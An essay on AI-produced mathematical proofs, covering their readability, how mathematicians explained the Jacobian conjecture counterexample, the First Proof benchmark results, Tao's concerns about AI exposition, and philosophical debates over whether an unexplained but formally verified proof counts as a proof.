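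The table gives little support to the idea that counterexamples are easier to follow than general proofs. Its most readable proof, the one for problem 1196, is a general proof. A reader can examine a counterexample directly, and in July, Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fitted into a social-media post. But a flow that breaks down is also a counterexample, to the claim that smooth flows stay smooth, and most of the work lies in proving that it breaks down. When Tao wrote that summer about another counterexample, to a conjecture about shifting a function in time and frequency, he called his post *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*.

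Familiar methods make a proof easier to follow, but they are not enough either. Scientific American reported on one AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects to see more "supposedly ‘hard’ problems having ‘easy’ solutions", because experts and students avoid problems with a forbidding reputation. This is a good explanation of problem 1196. But the Riemann proof also seems to consist largely of known tools. A mathematician can follow a new combination of three familiar ideas much more easily than a chain of thousands of steps that draws on most of modern number theory, even if every step is familiar to somebody.

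Expert guidance during the search seems to make little difference to whether people can follow a proof. Price was an amateur and Sumner was not a mathematician, yet the proofs they prompted were readable. The Riemann proof was hard to read even though Alpöge, a number theorist, had supplied its starting idea. He was attempting something far harder, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that people can come to understand a proof without an expert steering the model, provided that experts work on it afterwards.

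That later work is a better candidate. People at Anthropic wrote a shorter version of the zeta proof and improved the text of the invariant subspace paper. For the ten results OpenAI released in August, people prepared the manuscripts with the model before it formalized the arguments, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's October release was 37 times as large, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* the company promised better exposition in future, which amounts to admitting that these papers needed it. Both companies had a commercial reason to make a few showpieces readable, but they have much less reason to do this for the 300th result in a batch.

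Part of this may run in the opposite direction, though, because shorter proofs are easier to polish. A company's staff can polish a five-page proof in a couple of weeks, but Alpöge, however willing, could not have polished the Riemann proof in that time. The length of the argument probably matters most, and the effort people put into the write-up decides whether readers can follow a proof of moderate length. The quasi-Riemann paper is in this middle range, and the shortened versions of the Riemann proof may be too.

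### How far this limits Tao's worry

The readable proofs are good evidence that AI proofs are not opaque by nature. The invariant subspace problem is a particularly strong example, because experts had failed for decades to solve this major problem, and the solution turned out to be shorter than many homework assignments. A famous problem can have a short proof that people missed, and a machine that searches widely may sometimes find it.

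Tao predicted an AI proof that no one could explain, and one has occurred. His warning holds even if most AI proofs can be understood. The other results suggest that more opaque proofs are likely where the shortest argument a model finds is long and crosses many specialities, or where nobody has a reason to rewrite it.

The number of proofs is a separate difficulty, and it can affect readable papers too. If each of the 372 October problems needed one specialist for two weeks, the total would be about 14 years of work for one person. The world has enough mathematicians to share that work once, but they might not do it for every release, especially if a newer model could make the result obsolete before they finish, as happened with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

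A selection effect also makes AI proofs look more readable than they are. Lichtman could praise the proof of problem 1196 on the day he read it because it took so little time to read. Reporters can explain a one-page proof to the public, and companies choose which results to promote. OpenAI described its ten August results as a selection. People were also sending Bloom's website papers of 100 to 200 pages, which he said nobody was going to read. Comparisons like this one leave those papers out, and nobody knows whether they contain good ideas or even how many are correct.

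A fairer test would take 30 random October results, give each to a suitable specialist for two weeks, and then have the specialists explain the proofs to colleagues and take questions. Until someone does that, the least biased evidence comes from problems so famous that people would have tried to read any solution, such as Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem. Within a week of release, outsiders had a complete written explanation of only one of these three solutions, the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem.

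## How a checked proof gets explained, and how much of that AI can do

A step-by-step explanation like Badea's lets a specialist follow a proof, but mathematicians usually want more before they use a result freely. They want to know which idea the proof depends on most and which steps were detours. They look for lemmas, the smaller results inside a proof, that might help with other problems, and they want to see how the argument relates to earlier papers. They also like to hear what the proof's author tried without success, so that others don't repeat it.

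Mathematicians recently did much of this work for the Komlós conjecture. The conjecture says that if you have a collection of arrows, each at most one unit long, you can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant, however many arrows and dimensions there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what happened after Guo, Fang and Lu released the first proof. That proof relied on advanced techniques and gave a constant of about 7.5, which an AI-assisted proof by Akbas and Sra lowered to about 6.9. Many of the techniques were needed only to keep the constant small, and Bandeira wrote a simpler version without them. Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof. Bansal simplified a third, algorithmic proof and explained how it differed from earlier attempts.

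A good exposition can also lead to new results. Sendov's conjecture is that if all the roots of a polynomial lie in a disc of radius 1, then the derivative is zero somewhere within distance 1 of each root. Lech Mazur released a proof, and Tao wrote a streamlined account of it. *Geometry-Guided Proof Distillation for Sendov's Conjecture* (2026) credits Tao's account with making its further improvement possible.

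A proof that leaves out the earlier literature can mislead readers about which parts matter. At Stanford, Tao said GPT's solution to Erdős problem 1196 was very nice but frustrating to read. (He said it was about 10 pages long; other reports say one.) One of its key lemmas is exactly Mertens's theorem, a standard result about primes, but the AI proved it without naming it. A human author would have cited Mertens instead of proving the theorem again. Readers who don't recognize the theorem may think it is the main part of the argument.

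### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is a good case to follow from beginning to end because the AI's answer fits on three lines. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another of the same length, using a polynomial for each output. Some of these maps can be reversed by another polynomial map. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²) is reversed by the one that turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²).

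The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches area or volume near a point. If the determinant is not zero there, the map is reversible close to that point. The Jacobian conjecture, based on a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, is that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

On 19 July 2026, the day of the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. He announced it on X in a casual post that gave Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* its title. The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z, which may be complex, and returns these three:

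```
1.  (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2.  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3.  2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

To accept it, you need to check that the determinant is constant and that the map is not reversible. The second check takes a few minutes by hand. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the input from the output. For the second of these points, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The outputs are then

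−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,
−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,
2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at (0, 0, 0), because the outputs near that point are approximately z, y and 2x. Elsewhere the calculation is longer, but routine algebra for a computer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its verification in Isabelle, another proof assistant, to 20 July. Other people published checks in Lean the same day.

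### Why such a map exists

After these checks, the map still looked like what Tao called a "massive miracle". In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new, he pointed out that the Jacobian determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant one, and that all of them must be zero. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find a map that worked.

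Squaring the nonzero complex numbers is reversible near every point but not as a whole. The numbers 3 and −3 both have the square 9, so the map is two-to-one, but if you know that the original number was close to 3, you can recover it from its square. Zero has to be left out because the two square roots merge there. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also has to be reversible near every point but not as a whole, without leaving any points out.

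Two days after the announcement, Tao posted an explanation based on multiplying polynomials. For example, s²t − t³/4 equals t × (s − t/2) × (s + t/2), so you can write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor you use as the linear one. This makes the multiplication three-to-one. But if the product changes slightly, its factors also change slightly. Unless the old linear polynomial divides the quadratic, only one of the new factors will be close to it, so you can reverse the multiplication for nearby products.

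A linear polynomial as + bt has two coefficients, and a quadratic cs² + dst + et² has three. Tao imposed two conditions on these five numbers:

- a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left side is called the resultant, and it is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a factor, so this condition excludes the bad cases. It also stops anyone from doubling one polynomial and halving the other.
- ad + bc = 1. This fixes the coefficient of s²t in the product.

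The pairs and the products each have three dimensions left. In these terms, Alpöge's three points are the three ways of splitting s²t − t³/4.

Tao still had to show that the pairs form ordinary three-dimensional space rather than some other curved shape. For each nonzero value of a, b and c can be chosen freely and the conditions then determine d and e, so the pairs form a plane. If a = 0, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1. Dividing the first by the second gives b = 1, so c = 1 too. This leaves d and e free, so the pairs again form a plane. Tao checked that the planes fit together properly, and changing to suitable coordinates gave him Alpöge's map. He admitted that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this works, but his account relies on only a few coincidences instead of about 1,300.

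On 23 July David Speyer gave a more visual explanation, which Gao (2026) works out in detail in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. From a point outside a parabola you can draw two tangents to it, so you can describe the point in two ways by naming a tangent and a position along it. With a suitable cubic curve, a typical point has three such descriptions if you allow complex numbers. The descriptions merge only on the curve. Speyer's construction adds a third dimension and changes the variables so that the places where they merge move off to infinity.

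This construction also explains why the determinant is constant. Let γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z. The five steps multiply volumes by x³, 1, γ, 2γ² and 1/(γx)³. Everything cancels except the 2, which becomes −2 when you list the outputs in Alpöge's order. A few further conditions ensure that all the outputs are polynomials.

### How someone might have found it

Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, but it was not at all clear to him how Alpöge had found the example. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) showed how someone could have found it by hand. Van den Essen began with x + x²y + x³z as the map's third output. This equals x(1 + xy + x²z), and no output of a reversible polynomial map can factor like that, because reversing the map would turn it into a single variable, which can't be factored that way. So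 any polynomial map with this output and a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant would be a counterexample.

He then made the simplest choice at each stage, such as having z appear only to the first power in the other two outputs. Solving for the remaining coefficients gave him a determinant of −1/9 and a map that is the same as Alpöge's after rescaling the variables. The algebra is elementary, but van den Essen already knew Alpöge's map, and his former student Stefan Maubach had pointed out to him that one of its outputs factors. Before July, nobody making these choices could have known there was anything to find.

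Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples the day after Alpöge's announcement, and Gao gave new ones in four and five dimensions. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) lists July papers with counterexamples to a conjecture about Gaussian moments and another about Hessians.

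AI helped with some of this explanatory work. Tao discussed the problem with GPT-5.6 and had it confirm several calculations, in an exchange that Alberto says ran to thousands of words. Gao says the main idea and framework were his own, and Claude assisted with the proofs and the writing. Both mathematicians had already decided what kind of explanation they wanted.

### First Proof's second batch

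First Proof, a non-profit project that tests AI systems on research problems, is the best place to see how AI explains a proof without a mathematician guiding it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems whose contributors had solved them in at most eight pages but had not published the solutions. In preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit, leading public models solved none of the ten.

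The organizers then ran four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, each from a different academic team, were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. Tao was one of the senior researchers on the UCLA team, which built one of the harnesses. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and at least two read each answer. They gave most weight to correctness but also commented on novelty, writing and citations. An answer passed if they judged it essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions, and failed if it needed major revisions or was rejected.

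| System | Passing answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Individual answers cost between $8 and $951. ProofCouncil submitted only nine answers because of a technical fault, and the Momus team also reported faults in its run.

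These pass rates measure correctness much more than writing, because the organizers told referees to give any correct and comprehensible answer at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. The referees' comments are more useful for judging the writing. Referees often found that an answer handled the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments". One answer explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. One referee found that a correct answer followed the human proof's general strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

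Missing context can weaken a system's results as well as its explanations. One problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for some separate values, such as p = 1/2 and p = 1/3, and the referees thought part of the argument was new. But ProofCouncil didn't recognize that its main tool was a case of a known conjecture. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to settle every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. This range is tiny, but the contributors considered the connection to the conjecture the main novelty of their own solution.

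Some answers got better reviews. Referees called one the "closest facsimile" to something an actual mathematician might write, and they thought the exposition of another was perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution. ProofCouncil also gave a correct and novel answer to a problem about randomly disturbed equations, which had taken the problem's contributors four to five weeks. Referees still wanted that answer to state the role of the crucial lemma before proving it.

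### Proofs that read too smoothly

In his essay, Tao makes much the same complaints as the referees. He says AI proofs are nearly flawless in spelling, grammar and formatting, but often dwell on trivial points, rush or even obscure the newest part, and omit the overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue. Good prose also makes weak mathematics harder to spot. Bad writing and misplaced emphasis used to reveal bad mathematicians, "but AI has broken that signal", he says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*.

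Tao worries that further polishing could make proofs easy to read but hard to learn from. Human authors tend to leave traces of the parts they struggled with, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times. He calls this "natural friction", and it helps readers see where to slow down. Typos and poor organization are artificial friction, which doesn't help readers. An AI that polishes a text may remove both kinds, making the hard step as easy to read as the routine ones.

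His example is the late Jean Bourgain, a Fields Medallist. The essay reproduces a page from a 1991 Bourgain paper annotated by a younger and "very frustrated" Tao. By struggling through such papers, Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought the papers out.

Tao is right that readers need to know where the difficulty is, but an author can simply tell them. An AI could do the same if it knew what people find hard. Its failed attempts might be a clue, although a step that takes a model many tries could be easy for a person. Tao's second claim, that the struggle itself teaches something, is harder to accept. The evidence for it is one exceptionally gifted reader's experience, which leaves out everyone who gave up on Bourgain. Tao later published a guide to Bourgain's methods, presumably to spare other people some of the frustration.

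### If AI learns to explain its own proofs

Most of these faults look fixable, and Tao expects AI exposition to improve. He told his Stanford audience that better prompting can correct some of them. In his experience, asking another AI to improve the exposition "helps a little". Developers may not have tried very hard to improve it yet. For example, the prompt OpenAI supplied for First Proof's second batch asked for a complete and rigorous proof with careful lemmas, but not for an overview or the main idea.

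In the third batch, in October, referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer needed 0.5 for correctness to pass, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. But First Proof (2026) reported that exposition remained "generally weak", and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for it.

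This supports Tao's view that AI has improved faster at proving than at explaining. It doesn't show how fast the writing is improving, because the problems and the scoring both changed between batches. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the batches' results for that reason. Citations did get substantially better, and they improved further when a system put more work into them. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil uses Astra as a base model, and the additional work brought the cost of its run to $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's.

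AI explanations also seem to get better when a person says what is unclear. According to its *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI had experts comment on some of its first-batch proofs, then asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof is a more ambitious case of a person directing the work. So AI can already do a lot of the writing and calculation needed to digest a proof, but it is less reliable at deciding, without help, what a reader needs to know.

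### How to tell whether an explanation has worked

In his essay, Tao applies his talk-and-questions test to publication, suggesting as a rule of thumb that authors who can't give a clear, properly credited talk on a result shouldn't publish it. This is a good test of authors but a weaker test of a written explanation, since a speaker may understand a proof that the paper explains badly. First Proof's exposition scores record what referees thought of the writing, so a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from could still score well.

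Testing what readers can do afterwards would be more informative. Mathematicians with similar backgrounds could study the same proof with different explanations, some by people and some by AI, and then answer questions that none of the texts had answered. One question about the Jacobian counterexample might be whether a similar map can send four typical points to the same place, where Alpöge's sends three. Someone who had only checked his map would have little idea, but a reader who understood Speyer's explanation would look for a curve with four tangents through a typical point, and Gao shows that this works. Another question might be what goes wrong in Tao's version if the resultant is 0. The linear polynomial then divides the quadratic, so you can no longer tell from a nearby product which factor was which.

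The same method could test natural friction by giving half the readers a polished proof and the other half a version that keeps the author's false starts. The organizers would need specialists who had not already seen an explanation, and for a problem as famous as the Jacobian conjecture, they would have had about two days to find them.

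## Whether a proof nobody can explain counts as a proof

The day after Alpöge released his code, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it and called it a proof. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede put "proof" in quotation marks in the title of their essay about the code. The two sides disagree about what a proof is, and Tao's view is somewhere between theirs.

### Hilbert's definition

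About a century ago, the German mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, where one is some statement A and the other says that A implies the new statement. Suppose the axioms include lines 1, 2 and 4 below. Then this is a proof that 12² is even:

1. 12 is a multiple of 4.
2. If 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even.
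3. 12 is even. (from 1 and 2)
4. If 12 is even, then 12² is even.
5. 12² is even. (from 3 and 4)

You could check this list without knowing what "even" means, by comparing the wording of the lines. The definition sets no limit on length and doesn't require anyone to read the proof, so a proof of 17 million lines can qualify as easily as one of five. Lean's rules differ in detail, but anyone who accepts the definition has little reason to ask for more than a certificate.

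The philosopher Paul Teller defended this kind of answer in 1980, in a passage quoted in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017). Teller thought that a good mathematician's proof was still a proof in the ordinary sense even if he couldn't follow it himself. He thought the same of a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow, as long as the computer uses the same methods of proof as people.

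Mathematicians don't write proofs that meet Hilbert's definition. Devlin (2014), in *What is a proof, really?*, said he had never seen a proof that truly fitted the textbook definition, and Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knew of nobody who had tried to submit an article written in Hilbert's system. The usual defence of the definition is that a written proof is correct if somebody could expand it into a formal one, which DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, call the Standard View. On this view, the formal proof is the real one, and the written proof is an assurance that it exists.

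DeDeo and Duede object that a formal proof may confirm a theorem without confirming a particular argument for it. They give a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, multiply all the whole numbers up to N, and add 1. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so it must be a new prime. But for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct argument shows only that the result has a prime factor larger than N. Lean can certify that there is no largest prime, but this doesn't make the faulty argument valid.

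The objection matters for Navier–Stokes, because the written argument differed from the one Lean had checked. It matters much less for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge published no written argument that could differ from the code. The code is the only candidate for a proof, and it meets Hilbert's standard.

### Tao's "incomplete" proof

Tao says that a proof nobody can explain properly "should be viewed as incomplete", even if it has been formally verified. Mathematicians usually call a proof incomplete when a step is missing, but the proof assistant's kernel would have rejected a proof like that. Tao still calls the unexplained argument a proof, but he thinks it lacks a person who can explain it.

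Tao's standard is lower than it might seem, because a proof can be explained long before it is ready for a textbook. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved in 216 pages that certain geometric shapes can be smoothed out, and later mathematicians reduced the proof to 10 or 20 pages. Hironaka could explain his original version, so it was complete by Tao's standard, even though nobody had yet found what Tao would call the right proof.

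Tao's standard also allows a proof to become complete without anyone changing it. The Riemann code of 20 November hadn't changed by the end of the month, but people could now explain parts of it that nobody could explain on the first day. Tao doesn't say how much explanation is enough, or whether ten people who each understand a tenth of a proof can complete it together.

### De Toffoli and Duede's objection

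De Toffoli and Duede, writing about Navier–Stokes in September, distinguished two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to other experts and use in further work. They hold that a genuine proof must be both. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of its ideas, so mathematicians seldom had to choose between the two.

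They compared OpenAI's result to "42", the computer's answer to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They admitted that OpenAI had supplied much more than that, and that the Lean proof secured certainty, but they still called the result an answer rather than a solution. They could also quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes and says it wants a proof for Navier–Stokes because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

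They are just as strict about arguments that are intelligible but logically incomplete. Their example is a theorem by William Thurston about three-dimensional spaces. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that it combined great insight with proofs that were not complete enough, which could make it a "roadblock" for other mathematicians.

In the essay on the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle each person can check it alone. They say a proof has to be intelligible and shareable for this to be possible. In the introduction, they say that the AI proofs have not given people insight or understanding.

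The argument about justification is the weaker of the two. If Lean provides certainty, people can be justified in believing a theorem whose proof they don't understand. They don't have to trust Anthropic either, since anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check, and a sceptic can write a new kernel. De Toffoli and Duede's better argument is that mathematicians want ideas from a proof. But this shows only that an unexplained proof is disappointing, not that it isn't a proof.

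Their definition requires a proof to be intelligible to people, which also means that the same code could fail to be a proof in November and become one the following summer. It might even stop being one if everyone who understood it died. Tao's wording avoids this strange result, because there is nothing odd about an incomplete proof becoming complete.

### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers have had most of this argument before, about the four colour theorem. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour the counties of England with no two neighbours matching. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough for every map.

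They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then showed that it must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries, and that no arrangement on the list can occur in a smallest map. In the simplest case, a country has only three neighbours. Merging it with one of them gives a smaller map, so four colours are enough. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the original map didn't need five.

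Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem that dealt with each of these cases, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong, and nobody noticed until 1890. Appel and Haken replaced that argument with 1,834 arrangements of countries, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. Their proof also included over 400 pages of details on microfiche, which Haken's daughter helped to check by hand.

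In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a traditional proof is convincing, can be formalized and is surveyable, meaning that a person can check every step. Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and could be formalized, but nobody could check all its steps in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to trust that the computer and its program had worked properly, which is an empirical matter, as it is with a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that part of the proof was an experiment and that the theorem was "the first mathematical proposition to be known a posteriori", meaning from experience and not by reasoning alone.

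Tymoczko imagined a case much like Tao's, in which a supercomputer reports a proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. The proof is so long and complex that no mathematician can understand it except in the most general terms. He asked whether people would have enough faith in computers to accept it.

Secco and Pereira point out that he used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof and sometimes to mean checking each step. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who made surveyability a theme in the philosophy of mathematics, meant a third thing. According to Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Wittgenstein required that people be able to reproduce a proof and recognize it as the same proof, but not that it be short or easy.

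Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If people worry that a computer made a mistake, they are worrying about whether the proof is correct, which doesn't make it a new kind of proof. The mathematician Edward Swart pointed out that proofs by cases range from ones people can do in their heads to ones that need a computer.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculations have an empirical side even when people do them, since someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on eyesight and memory. Wong objects that both this reply and Tymoczko's argument mistake what makes a calculation possible for what justifies its result. If you use a lemma you proved yesterday, you rely on your memory, but "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of your theorem. On this view, a person can use a computer and still know a theorem by reason alone.

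The logician Dag Prawitz accepted Tymoczko's point that people know such a theorem only from experience, but he added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. Kempe's mistake supports Prawitz, since anyone could have surveyed that proof and the mistake still went unnoticed for 11 years. Tymoczko was right that mathematicians were trusting a machine, but he made human checking sound safer than it was.

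### What happened to the proofs that were too long to read

Some mathematicians did not accept the four-colour proof at first. After one of the first talks on it, at Berkeley in 1977, Appel said that people over 40 couldn't believe a computer proof was correct, while people under 40 couldn't believe 700 pages of hand calculations were. In 1981 a student found a significant error in the hand-checked part, and Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book.

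In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a shorter proof of the four-color theorem, with 633 arrangements. Thomas still wrote in 1998, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner formalized the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, so nobody had to trust the special-purpose programs anymore. But no one has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

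Mathematicians are still building on the four colour theorem. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) presents a much faster way to colour maps. The earlier proofs guaranteed only one useful arrangement at a time, but the new one guarantees a number proportional to the map's size, so a program can handle many at once. For a map with a million countries, the work falls from roughly a trillion steps to roughly 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The new proof is still not simpler, since it uses 8,202 arrangements.

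The classification of finite simple groups is different, because people wrote nearly all of it. It fills well over 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that it was complete and began to use it widely, typically to prove statements about all finite groups. But one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. For about 20 years, mathematicians relied on a theorem whose proof was incomplete in the ordinary sense. Specialists have been publishing a more orderly second version, volume by volume, since 1994.

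Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture combined several hundred pages of argument with several gigabytes of computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. Hales wasn't satisfied, so he organized a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. Scientific American's *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All* describes the result as machine-verified from start to finish.

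The largest of these proofs concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where a² + b² = c². It answers whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can do this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There were too many colourings to check one by one, so their program reduced them to about a trillion cases and ruled out every one, producing a proof of about 200 terabytes.

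A separate team later confirmed the result with a checker it had formally proved correct. Heule went on to use similar methods for a proof ten times as large, on another colouring problem. The 200-terabyte proof shows that 7,825 is the limit but does not explain why, and the result is hard to use for anything else.

All four results are now accepted theorems, so mathematicians have in practice sided with Teller. They also kept working on three of the four proofs for decades, as you would expect if they shared Tao's view that a correct proof can leave work to do. De Toffoli and Duede's definition fits this history less well. It fits the classification, whose parts specialists understood, but fits the Pythagorean triples proof poorly, because there is little to understand there beyond the search method.

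### What is different about AI proofs

Appel and Haken knew what their computer was checking at every stage and why those checks would be enough. In terms that Secco and Pereira borrow from the philosopher Bradley Bassler, the proof lacked local surveyability, because nobody could follow every step, but it had global surveyability, because people could see why the steps were sufficient.

When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, not even he had that kind of overview of the whole argument. In the announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he says he guided the work to "the right situation" by analogy with a simpler problem, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe". People who understand Lean's kernel do know why a proof that passes it must be correct, but the reason is the same for every proof, and they learn nothing about prime numbers from it.

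It also used to take longer to become certain of a proof than to explain it. Appel and Haken could explain their strategy in 1976, but the formal proof came 29 years later. For the Kepler conjecture, the delay was 16 years. During those years, doubts about correctness gave people a reason to rework the arguments. The Riemann proof had its certificate within a day, so anyone who studies it now must have a reason other than doubt about its correctness.

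The number of proofs has changed as well. Between 1976 and 2016, mathematicians faced only a handful of famous proofs that were too long to read, and they could argue about each one for years. OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems in a single day. Many are readable, but if even a small share were not, they would outnumber the unreadable proofs that philosophers had to discuss in those 40 years.

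### Belief, credit and when the job is done

Much of this dispute would disappear if people used one word for a proof that passes the kernel and another for a proof that somebody can explain. They would still disagree about a few other things, but less than they might expect about what to believe. Tao accepts that a verified proof can be correct, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that Lean gives certainty. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) holds that people can have every reason to trust the Navier–Stokes certificate and still lack an illuminating account of the mechanism.

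A certificate is also better evidence than mathematicians have often had. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof but had no first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, and he wrote that "someone like that deserves to be right" about Haken, who had modestly said that the two of them did only the last 20% of the work.

People still have to judge the formal statement. DeDeo and Duede mention an early attempt to formalize a famous theorem about primes with a definition under which there were no primes, so the result was true but empty. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured how much a person has to read to rule out such mistakes in one release of ten AI proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, but only 0.263% of the code needed human judgement. For a conjecture by Alain Connes about certain infinite groups, that was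 223 lines. Almost anyone who knows Lean could read those in an afternoon, but deciding whether they match what Connes meant takes a few days for a specialist who also reads Lean fluently.

The disagreement about credit is more serious. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example of what Tao called the incentive gap: once Math Inc. had formalized the sphere-packing result, nobody stood to gain much by cleaning up its code. He expects a growing library of correct results with proofs that no human has ever understood, which he calls "Mathslop". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" academic credit similar to that for proving an open problem. If mathematicians did this, it would matter much less whether they called Alpöge's code a proof, because whoever explained it could also expect a reward.

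The deepest disagreement is about when a problem counts as solved. In October, a month before Alpöge's release, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) concluded that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand "would not have the same value", because people care about the problem largely in the hope of using the techniques elsewhere. In its view, the goal should be a readable argument together with a Lean proof that faithfully matches it. Cohn likewise says that answers can be useful but are not the goal of academic mathematics.

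The controversy over the proof of the four-colour theorem suggests that many mathematicians have long wanted to understand proofs. In a 1994 passage that jasonhong quoted in an online discussion, Thurston wrote that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

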